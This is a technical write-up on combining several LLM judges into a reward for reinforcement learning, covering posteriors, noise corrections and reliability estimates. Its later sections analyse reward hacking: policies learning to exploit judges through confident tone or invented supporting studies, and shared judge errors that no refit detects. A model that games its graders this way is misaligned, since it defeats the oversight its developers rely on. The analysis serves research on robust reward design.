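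The three rewards also differ in how they depend on the prior, which is the estimated share of correct responses. The prior adds the same constant to every response's log-odds, and subtracting the group mean removes it. An error in the prior therefore doesn't directly affect a log-odds reward, although it can still distort the judges' estimated rates. The hard label is the most sensitive to the prior. For a response that only A passed, the label would flip from 0 to 1 if the prior rose from 0.5 to 0.6.

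### Saturation and unanimous verdicts

As a panel grows, most posteriors move close to 0 or 1. Take nine judges, each with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and a prior of 0.5. Every pass multiplies the odds by four and every fail divides them by four:

| Passes out of nine | Posterior | Log-odds | Posterior if the panel is worth 2.18 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.999996 | 12.5 | 0.95 |
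| 7 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.985 | 4.2 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

With the posterior as the reward, a response with seven passes gets practically the same reward as one with nine. This would be right if the judges were independent, because both responses would almost certainly be correct. But judges share errors, and Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that ignoring this can make the posterior confidently wrong. The last column applies a rough correction that multiplies the log-odds by 2.18/9, where 2.18 is the effective number of votes Kohli measured for nine judges on the MNLI dataset. This restores the difference in reward between seven passes and nine. Kohli's judges were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous, which is much closer to the corrected value of 0.95 for nine passes than to the uncorrected 0.999996.

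The log-odds reward never saturates, but it strongly rewards unanimity. Changing one judge's verdict from fail to pass adds 2.8 to the reward, whether it is the fifth pass or the ninth. The fifth pass raises the posterior from 0.2 to 0.8, while the ninth raises it by less than 0.0001. A policy trained on log-odds therefore still gains 2.8 from changing the last fail to a pass, even when that judge failed the response only for its style, or was the only one to detect a mistake.

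Log-odds are also sensitive to errors in rates near 0 or 1. If a judge's sensitivity is 0.9, a pass from that judge adds 4.5 to the log-odds when its specificity is estimated at 0.99, and 6.8 when it is estimated at 0.999. A few hundred wrong responses are too few to tell those two values apart reliably, and the reward is infinite if the estimate is exactly 1. A developer who uses log-odds therefore has to limit either the estimated rates or the reward. Shrinking all the log-odds by the same factor doesn't help in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor.

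### What reliability changes in an update

If the Dawid-Skene assumptions hold and correct responses receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, the judges' reliability affects how noisy the update is but not its average direction. Each judge's error rates then depend only on whether the response is correct, so all correct responses to a prompt have the same expected reward, and so do all wrong ones, whatever formula combines the verdicts. The expected update on that prompt therefore has the same direction as an update based on the true labels.

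El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove this for a single pass/fail verdict. They show that GRPO's expected update on a prompt equals the update under true labels multiplied by

$$(s+c-1)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Here $s$ and $c$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true labels among responses to that prompt, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. This factor is simply the correlation between verdict and correctness, and the same argument covers a reward built from several verdicts. For judges A, B and C on a prompt where half of the responses are correct, the correlations are:

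| Reward | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.67 |
| Judge A alone | 0.70 |
| Hard label | 0.71 |
| Log-odds | 0.76 |
| Posterior | 0.76 |

GRPO standardises the rewards, so the noise in the update is about the same in each case, while the signal grows with the correlation. A majority vote needs roughly 30% more responses than the posterior to give an equally precise update. The posterior is therefore useful, but a developer could instead use a majority vote and sample more responses.

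The weights matter more when judges' errors depend on what a response looks like. Suppose B and C always pass an answer written in a confident tone, while A ignores tone. With a majority vote, a wrong answer in a confident tone always gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer in a plain tone averages 0.88, so training would favour the wrong answer. With the posterior as the reward, the confident wrong answer averages 0.46 and the plain correct one 0.79, so training would favour the correct answer.

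Weighting also makes the reward easier to exploit through the judge with the most weight. If the confident tone fooled only judge A, the average posterior of a wrong answer would rise from 0.21 to 0.65, which is higher than the 0.58 such an answer would earn from a majority vote.

### Correcting a single judge's verdict

A developer with only one judge can still try to correct its verdicts. If $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the standard correction is

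$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the judge's sensitivity and FPR is its false positive rate. For judge A this turns a pass into 1.14 and a fail into −0.29. Correct responses then earn exactly 1 on average, since 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and wrong ones earn 0.

This correction has no effect in standard GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and standardising the rewards within each group cancels both. If A passes eight of 16 responses, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the correction. The rates can differ between prompts, as long as all responses to the same prompt share the same rates, because each group is standardised separately. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out, as do Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards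 under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both teams therefore change the update as well as the reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the verdicts with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true labels. For judge A with eight passes out of 16, this multiplies every advantage in the group by about 1.4. The larger advantages make up for the signal lost to noise, but the change can't affect which responses have positive advantages. The method also becomes unstable on hard prompts. If A passes only two of 16 responses, fewer than its false positive rate alone would produce, the estimated variance of the true labels is negative. The method then substitutes a small positive number, and dividing by that number can give very large advantages to the two passed responses, even though both passes are probably mistakes.

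They tested the method on grade-school maths problems with small policies and pass/fail verdicts from reward models, which are networks trained to score responses. They estimated each reward model's error rates from about 1,500 problems with known answers, half of which they had altered to make them wrong. The table shows the accuracy of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training with GRPO | Rewarded by Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Rewarded by AceMath-7B-RM |
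|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Corrected verdicts, usual standard deviation | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Corrected verdicts, estimated true standard deviation | 79.1% | 75.2% |

By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, the first two rows describe the same update, so their results should differ only by chance or because of some detail of the code. Yet they read the drop to 72.8% as confirmation that the formula alone is not enough. If chance alone can move the result by 3.7 points, the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are weak evidence that it works.

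Their Dr.GRPO experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number. This changed only the size of the reward relative to the rest of the training objective, which includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. With AceMath-7B-RM, the factor was 1.7, and a policy based on Llama-3.2-1B improved from 52.5% to 59.2%. In another test, they flipped 20% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones at random. The corrected reward brought the same policy to 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for training on the true labels. They suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, but a larger step size seems a simpler explanation. Uncorrected training with all rewards multiplied by the same factor would test this.

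Cai and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the corrected values directly as advantages. Besides the formula above, they propose a "forward" correction, which needs only the judge's false negative rate. Judge A has a false negative rate of 0.1, so a pass counts as +0.1 and a fail as −0.9. Correct responses then average zero, and the update mainly moves the model away from wrong ones.

Those two values are the verdict minus the judge's sensitivity, 1 − 0.9 and 0 − 0.9. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected update, so the forward correction has the same average direction whatever false negative rate the developer enters. That may explain why accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues deliberately entered wrong rates. With the standard formula, accuracy fell when they overestimated the error rates, because the formula's denominator became small and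 magnified the noise.

Even so, the measured gains were large. In one test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. An untrained policy averaged 20.3% on six maths benchmarks. Training on the uncorrected verdicts lowered this to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. If the corrections used the same rates for every response, this gain must come from some other difference in the update, such as the missing standardisation, rather than from knowledge of the rates.

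Cai and colleagues also tried a real judge. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and TinyV, a small language model, rechecked some of the answers the checker had marked wrong. They used the share that TinyV reversed as the false negative rate. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.1% with the forward correction, 41.1% with the rule-based checker alone and 29.6% with TinyV as the only judge.

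Corrections of this kind address only mistakes in applying the standard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, distinguishes these mistakes from specification errors, where the standard itself is wrong, and notes that a better judge fixes only the mistakes in applying it. If the rubric for the warfarin question doesn't mention bleeding, even a panel of perfect judges will pass an answer that leaves it out.

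### Correcting several judges

With several judges, the rates can change which response earns more, as they did for responses 3 and 4. But applying the single-judge formula to each judge and averaging the results would make matters worse. The formula divides each verdict by TPR − FPR, which is smallest for the least informative judge:

| Judge | Weight after separate correction | Weight in the log-odds |
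|---|---|---|
| A | 1.43 | 3.58 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.23 |
| C | 5.00 | 0.81 |

Correcting each judge separately removes its bias but gives the most weight to C, whose verdicts are close to guesses. Response 4, with a posterior of 0.33, would receive a reward of 1.37, while response 2, with a posterior of 0.89, would receive 0.18. The reward is still unbiased, since correct responses would receive 1 on average and wrong ones 0, but the noise from C would outweigh the other two judges' verdicts.

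A developer who wants to use the posterior also has to combine the verdicts before computing the advantage. GDPO, which *JudgePanel* (2026) uses to train a judge model on several rewards, instead standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results with fixed weights. If each reward were one judge's verdict, standardising would cancel every judge's correction, just as it does for a single judge. Reliability could then affect the advantage only through the fixed weights.

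### Judges have to rank answers to the same prompt

A judge can have high sensitivity and specificity but be useless as a reward. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of responses correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A judge that passes every response to an easy prompt and fails every response to a hard one has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity over all prompts. But it gives all responses to a prompt the same verdict, so every advantage is zero.

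Fitting the Dawid-Skene model to verdicts from all prompts can't expose such a judge, because several judges that respond only to difficulty would agree often and so look reliable. Comparing verdicts within prompts gives a better measure. Subtract each judge's average verdict on a prompt from its verdicts on that prompt, then compute the covariances between judges. If $p$ is the share of correct responses to a prompt, the model implies

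$$\mathrm{cov}_{\text{within}}(v_j, v_k) = \overline{p(1-p)}\,(s_j+c_j-1)(s_k+c_k-1)$$

where the bar is an average over prompts. This has the same form as the covariance formula in the section on the model, so three judges again determine the three terms up to a common factor. A judge that tracks only difficulty has a within-prompt covariance of zero with every other judge, and the developer can see this without any labels.

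Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large the difference can be. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scored response achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would bring over random ones. Landesberg trained no policy, and most of the candidates for a prompt came from different models or instructions. But GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one. By the inverse-square rule above, a developer who relied on 0.47 would underestimate the number of responses needed by a factor of about three.

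Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 instead compared 7,000 pairs of responses directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the captured improvement rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 500 deliberately easy pairs in the set raise these figures, and Landesberg found that direct comparisons didn't always help in stricter tests with four candidates.

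Ties also affect training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using judges that either answered true or false for each rubric criterion or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced reward ties in all eight settings. They led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four settings where the study measured its accuracy. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that ratings are the better format is weaker than the evidence that a judge's accuracy and usefulness can differ.

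Combining judges breaks ties, because three pass/fail judges with different error rates can produce eight different posteriors, while a majority vote produces only two values. More values don't automatically carry more information, though. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) calculates scores from the probabilities a judge assigns to different score tokens. Raising the number of possible scores from one to 20 increased the signal-to-noise ratio between correct and incorrect attempts only from 0.775 to 0.799.

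*RemoteZero* (2026) is another example of a score that doesn't predict training results. It trains a model to locate objects in geospatial images, with a second model checking each proposed region. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted correct regions most confidently, but using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker produced the best policy. The score used to compare checkers covers only correct regions, so it corresponds to sensitivity and ignores false positives. A checker that accepted every region would score perfectly, but the policy would learn nothing because every region would earn the same reward.

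### The nearest existing systems

Weaver comes closest to the Dawid-Skene side of the idea. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weaver converts scores from 33 judges and reward models to pass/fail votes and drops uninformative judges. It then fits a model in which each response has a hidden correct/wrong label and the judges' votes are independent given that label. Weaver needs correct answers for about 1% of the queries to estimate the share of correct responses, because pairwise agreement can't determine it. It estimates the judges' accuracies from their agreement rates and uses them to compute the posterior probability that a response is correct.

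Weaver uses this posterior to select a response, not to train the policy. A fixed model writes many responses to a query, and Weaver picks the one with the highest posterior. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the responses, the selected ones were right 87.7% of the time on average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also found that weights learned from a fully labelled dataset could beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. But when labels covered only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, which is a strong reason to learn from the unlabelled verdicts too.

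They did train one model, a small verifier with 400 million parameters that imitates Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute needed for verification by 99.97%. Such a model would make a panel much more practical as a reward. With 33 separate judges, grading the roughly 320,000 responses in one pass through the medical set of Gunjal and colleagues would take more than ten million calls.

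Other researchers have used similar estimates without training a policy. *FUSE* (2026) derives an estimate of the posterior from any three verifiers without labelled data. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to write programs that check room layouts and posters, then combines their votes with Weaver. Weaver's filter for bad verifiers failed on this task, so the researchers added a stricter one based on about ten labelled layouts. The combined verifier sends written feedback to the layout generator, which tries again with unchanged weights.

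In cross-model consensus, models solve the problem themselves instead of judging responses. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) has several models each solve a problem without seeing the candidate responses, then treats their most common answer as correct. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, choosing among 12 candidates this way was right 56.7% of the time, as often as a perfect selector would be. A majority vote over the candidates themselves was right 36.7% of the time, and a single model that scored the candidates was right 30.0% of the time.

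Liu used the consensus for selection, without fine-tuning any model. A developer could turn it into a reward by giving 1 to every response whose final answer matches the panel's. The panel solves each prompt once, so the developer could compute all its answers before training starts, and the policy's wording could not influence them. But this works only where a program can compare final answers, which rules out the warfarin question. The models can also share errors. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, they all agreed on the same wrong answer for 14.3% of questions. Training would reward that answer each time, and no disagreement would reveal the error.

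*Judging the Judges* (Liu et al.) trains a policy on the ratings of several LLM judges, using a method called RaRE. For each judge, RaRE computes the mean and variance of the rating from the probabilities the judge assigns to ratings from 1 to 5. It then averages the judges' mean ratings, weighting each by 1/(1 + variance). If the judges disagree by more than a set threshold, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the group mean, which gives the response an advantage of zero.

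The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 0.257 before training:

| Reward | Judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | one | 0.339 |
| Plain mean | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.307 |
| Plain mean, disagreements dropped | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.347 |
| Confidence weights | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.330 |
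| Confidence weights, disagreements dropped (RaRE) | DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.364 |

The increase from 0.307 to 0.364 comes from changing both the judges and the method. Within each pair, dropping disagreements added 0.040 and 0.034, which seems to account for most of the benefit. Dropping treats both judges as equally reliable, which makes sense when nobody knows which one is right. A posterior would have a similar effect without a separate rule, because when equally reliable judges disagree, it stays near the prior and the advantage is usually small. If one judge is much more reliable, the posterior moves toward that judge's verdict, and the response still contributes to training.

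GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and is also one of RaRE's two training judges, so the policy may have learned what this particular grader scores highly. However, on a subset of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.296, below those trained on Gemini (0.310) and DeepSeek (0.317), so training on the grader's own verdicts doesn't guarantee a high score. GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, avoids the problem because it has an answer key. RaRE scored 0.412 there and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question out of about 99 in the test half.

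Searches of preprints and the wider web up to October 2026 turned up no reinforcement-learning run that used a Dawid-Skene posterior over LLM judges as its reward. The existing systems each have some of the parts:

| | Source of the verdicts | How it estimates reliability | Trains a policy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 33 judges and reward models | agreement, plus labels for 1% of queries | no |
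| LLM jury (Liu) | models that solve the problem | equal votes | no |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | one reward model | answer key | yes |
| Cai and colleagues | a rule-based checker and one judge | rechecking failed answers | yes |
| RaRE (Liu and colleagues) | two judges | confidence on each response | yes |

The predicted benefit of a posterior reward, such as a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.67 for a majority vote, is therefore calculated, and the calculation assumes that the rates are right and that the judges err independently.

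## Do the estimates stay valid when a policy is trained against them?

A judge's sensitivity is an average over the correct responses that a policy writes, and its specificity is an average over the wrong ones. For a single prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes response $y$ and $v_j(y)$ the probability that judge $j$ passes it. Then

$$s_j = \frac{\sum_{y\,\text{correct}} P(y)\,v_j(y)}{\sum_{y\,\text{correct}} P(y)} \qquad c_j = \frac{\sum_{y\,\text{wrong}} P(y)\,(1-v_j(y))}{\sum_{y\,\text{wrong}} P(y)}$$

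The policy appears in both formulas, so training it can change a judge's rates even if the judge never changes. In the earlier examples, the share of correct responses varied while the rates stayed fixed. Keeping the rates fixed is reasonable only if the wrong responses a policy writes late in training are as easy to catch as the ones it wrote at the start.

Medical researchers call this dependence the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). One reason, according to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, is that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is. Something similar can happen in training, because a policy makes fewer crude errors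 as it improves, and the subtle errors that remain are harder for a judge to catch.

Verifiers catch fewer mistakes when a stronger model writes the responses. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 response-writing models. The verifiers accepted most correct responses regardless of the writer, but they missed more of the stronger writers' errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a fall in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 in that study. Strong writers carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument, whereas weak writers contradicted themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern on difficult maths, where three frontier models all identified the weakest model's errors most easily.

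Those studies compared different writers rather than following one policy through training. But each update makes the policy a slightly different writer, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing one model's judge calibration for another can distort the results even when the judge's rates differ only moderately between the two. The rates don't always get worse with training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, judges that could see the reference answer accepted no wrong answers in samples of 100 from before and after training.

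### An exact case

With a few assumptions, we can calculate what training does to the rates. Many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy then maximises

$$F(P) = \sum_y P(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

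where $R(y)$ is the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring response. With the penalty, the best policy is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for $R(y)$ and substitute the result into $F$:

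$$F(P) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $P$ and $P_{\text{new}}$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So $F$ is largest at $P = P_{\text{new}}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this exponentially tilting the old policy by the reward. The formula requires a finite $Z$, so it doesn't apply to infinite rewards.

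Now let the reward be the log-likelihood ratio of the verdicts $v$:

$$R = \log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{correct})}{P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{wrong})}$$

This is the log-odds reward from the previous section without the prior, which makes no difference here. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies each response's probability by the likelihood ratio of its verdicts. Among wrong responses, the verdict pattern $v$ therefore becomes

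$$P_{\text{new}}(v \mid \text{wrong}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{wrong})\,\frac{P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{correct})}{P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{wrong})} = P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{correct})$$

After training, wrong responses get exactly the verdicts that correct responses got before. *RLVF* (2024) reports a similar result, where training on a reward equal to the log ratio of two policies turns one policy into the other at $\beta = 1$.

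Take one judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and let half of the responses be correct. A pass multiplies a response's probability by nine and a fail divides it by nine, before rescaling:

| Response | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passed | 45% | 9 | 88.9% |
| Correct, failed | 5% | 1/9 | 0.1% |
| Wrong, passed | 5% | 9 | 9.9% |
| Wrong, failed | 45% | 1/9 | 1.1% |

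Training raises the share of correct responses from 50% to 89%. But the judge's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.10, meaning it now rejects only 10% of wrong responses, because training has removed most of the ones it could recognise.

The same calculation for the panel of judges A, B and C from the earlier sections gives 91% correct responses after training:

| Judge | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
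|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each judge now passes wrong responses as often as it used to pass correct ones. Judge A was the best of the three and passed correct responses most often, so it now has the lowest specificity.

The old posterior is still correct in this case. Training multiplies the probability of each response with the same verdicts by the same factor, so it doesn't change what fraction of them are correct. If only Judge A passes a response, the probability that it is correct is 0.46 both before and after training. This holds only if the developer keeps both the old prior and the old rates. Updating the prior to 0.91 but not the rates would wrongly raise the posterior for that response to 0.90.

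### What the exact case assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that $\beta$ is 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In general, the verdicts on wrong responses follow

$$P_{\text{new}}(v \mid \text{wrong}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{wrong})^{1-1/\beta}\,P_{\text{old}}(v \mid \text{correct})^{1/\beta}$$

For the single judge above, this gives:

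| $\beta$ | Correct responses | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1 raises the share of correct responses by seven percentage points but cuts the specificity from 0.50 to 0.10. Lowering it further can add almost no correct responses, because only 90% of the responses this judge passes are correct.

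These values of $\beta$ apply only when the reward is the log-likelihood ratio. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. With a plain reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the specificity would fall to 0.10 at a $\beta$ of about 0.23. GRPO makes the comparison harder because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks as more responses pass. This makes the rewards larger relative to the penalty, which has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ during training.

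Another assumption is that a judge always gives the same response the same verdict. Suppose instead that its errors are random, so that on each call it passes any wrong response with probability 0.1 and any correct one with probability 0.9. All wrong responses are then equally likely to pass, so training can't favour the ones that fool the judge. At $\beta = 1$, the share of correct responses would reach 97% and the specificity would stay at 0.90.

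Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors of this random kind. For GRPO without a KL penalty, they derive how the share $w$ of wrong responses to a prompt changes over time:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{s+c-1}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the verdicts. If $s+c-1$ is positive, wrong responses eventually disappear, and a less accurate judge only delays this. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially flipped rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $s+c-1$, as predicted. They note that the error rates may drift during training, and the equation then gives only the current direction. In the exact case above, $s+c-1$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

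Real judges make both random and consistent errors. A policy can learn to exploit the consistent ones, which remain after averaging repeated calls.

The last assumption is that the judge has the same rates on every prompt. Suppose it never passes a wrong response on four-fifths of the prompts but passes half of them on the rest, so its average specificity is still 0.90. After training at $\beta = 1$ with the average rates, 99% of responses to the first group of prompts would be correct, but only 64% of responses to the second. About 87% of the remaining wrong responses would come from the second group.

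### How a flaw can spread

The old posterior stays correct only if training treats all responses with the same verdicts alike. Real training may not do this, because a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately. If it learns that a certain opening gets passes from the judges, it may use that opening on many prompts, including those where the answer is wrong.

The posterior can also be wrong when verdicts are random, if some wrong responses are more convincing than others. Suppose each judge draws a new verdict on every call. Half of the responses are correct, and each judge passes them with probability 0.90. Another 48% are plainly wrong and pass with probability 0.10. The remaining 2% are wrong and contain a flaw that no judge notices, such as an invented study that supports the answer, and they pass with probability 0.95.

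Suppose the reward is the log-odds computed from three such judges, assuming each has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. A flawed response then receives 5.93 on average and a correct one 5.27. At $\beta = 0.2$, this small difference multiplies the ratio of flawed to correct responses by 27. Plainly wrong responses disappear, and flawed ones grow from 2% to 52%. The average reward rises from about 0.2 to 5.6, even though the share of correct responses falls slightly, from 50% to 48%.

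### Why refitting can fail

If the rates change, the obvious remedy is to fit the Dawid-Skene model again on recent responses. This doesn't always help. Suppose that three judges grade the following mix, which includes the kind of flaw just described:

| Kind of response | Share | Each judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.90 |
| Wrong, with a flaw no judge notices | 48% | 0.95 |
| Plainly wrong | 12% | 0.10 |

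Within each kind, the judges' verdicts are independent. But the model allows only two kinds of response, so it has to combine two of the three. Correct and flawed responses get nearly the same verdicts, and the model treats both as correct:

| | Refitted model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct responses | 88% | 40% |
| Sensitivity of each judge | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Specificity of each judge | 0.89 | 0.22 |
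| Probability correct if all three judges pass | 0.9998 | 0.41 |

The refitted model reproduces the frequencies of all eight verdict patterns exactly. To the developer, the judges would look good and the policy would appear to be right 88% of the time. As with the copied judges earlier, collecting more responses wouldn't expose the error.

Allowing three kinds of response wouldn't solve the problem either. With enough judges and data, the model could separate the groups, but its estimates wouldn't show which group contains the correct responses. Flawed responses have the highest pass rate, so a developer who relied on the verdicts to identify the correct group would choose the flawed one.

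Refitting can also fail because the judges' verdicts covary too little after training. In the exact case with judges A, B and C, the covariance between A's and B's verdicts falls from 0.0875 to 0.0014, because nearly every response now passes both. The covariance between B's and C's verdicts is 0.0024, which is smaller than the sampling error in a batch of 1,024 responses. The verdicts are still independent among correct responses and among wrong ones, so a refit could in principle find the new rates, but estimating them from one batch would be nearly impossible.

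### When refitting does help

Refitting works well when the policy exploits only one judge. Suppose the mix of responses is the same, but only Judge A misses the flaw. B and C pass flawed responses 10% of the time, as they do other wrong ones. B and C agree on most responses and disagree with A on the flawed ones. A refit that starts from the majority vote can then recover the true values: 40% correct responses, and specificities of 0.22 for A and 0.90 for B and C. A's weight in the log-odds falls from 4.39 to 0.93, and the policy no longer gains reward from the flaw.

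If A and B both miss the flaw, a refit is likely to make the reward worse, because it would reduce the weight of C, the only judge that catches it.

Even a successful refit may stop working as training continues. Once A has less weight, responses that fool B or C earn more reward, and the policy can learn to produce those instead. Regular refits might correct for flaws that fool one judge at a time, but no refit removes the reward for a flaw that fools all of them, so a long training run would tend to favour such flaws.

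### Shared error cannot be seen from inside the panel

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this limit for judges that give numerical scores. They write judge $j$'s score for response $y$ as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y)$$

where $q$ is the response's quality, $b_j$ is the judge's constant bias on the prompt and $e_j$ is an error that varies from response to response. The constant bias can't change which response scores highest, so the policy can exploit only $e_j$.

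Suppose that each judge's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u_j$ that belongs to that judge alone. With $J$ judges, the error in the mean score has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}$$

while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their mean, is $\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$. If both parts have a variance of 0.5, a single judge has an error variance of 1, four judges bring it down to 0.625, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. Disagreement depends only on the independent part. A panel can therefore agree closely and be wrong, or disagree widely and have an accurate mean.

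Judges' scores provably can't reveal the error the judges share. If any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the responses is added to the quality and subtracted from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. For example, if every judge gives a response 8 out of 10, the response may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and every judge overrates it by 5. Afrin and Shihab conclude that separating the two cases takes outside information or further assumptions. The Dawid-Skene model adds the assumptions that there are only two kinds of response and that verdicts are independent, but the hidden flaw above violates them.

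Afrin and Shihab also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the prompts where the judges disagreed most, using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Over three pairs of runs, an outside judge scored these policies 0.023 higher on average than policies trained on random prompts. The 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to tell whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

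### How much can a search exploit?

Afrin and Shihab's main theorem concerns a simpler form of optimisation than training. A fixed model writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the panel picks the one with the highest mean score. The more responses there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a large error in its favour. If the error in the mean score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $V$, then

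$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} - \text{quality of the chosen response}] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2V\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the panel's average constant bias. The chosen response is also at most $2\sqrt{2V\log K}$ worse, on average, than the best of the $K$.

The table gives the first bound's search term for the example where half of a single judge's error variance is shared. The unit is the standard deviation of one judge's error.

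| $K$ | One judge | Four judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 2.63 |

The bound grows slowly with $K$, but adding judges doesn't lower it much. It is the same for unlimited judges at $K = 1{,}024$ as for one judge at $K = 32$, so squaring the number of candidates cancels the largest possible gain from averaging.

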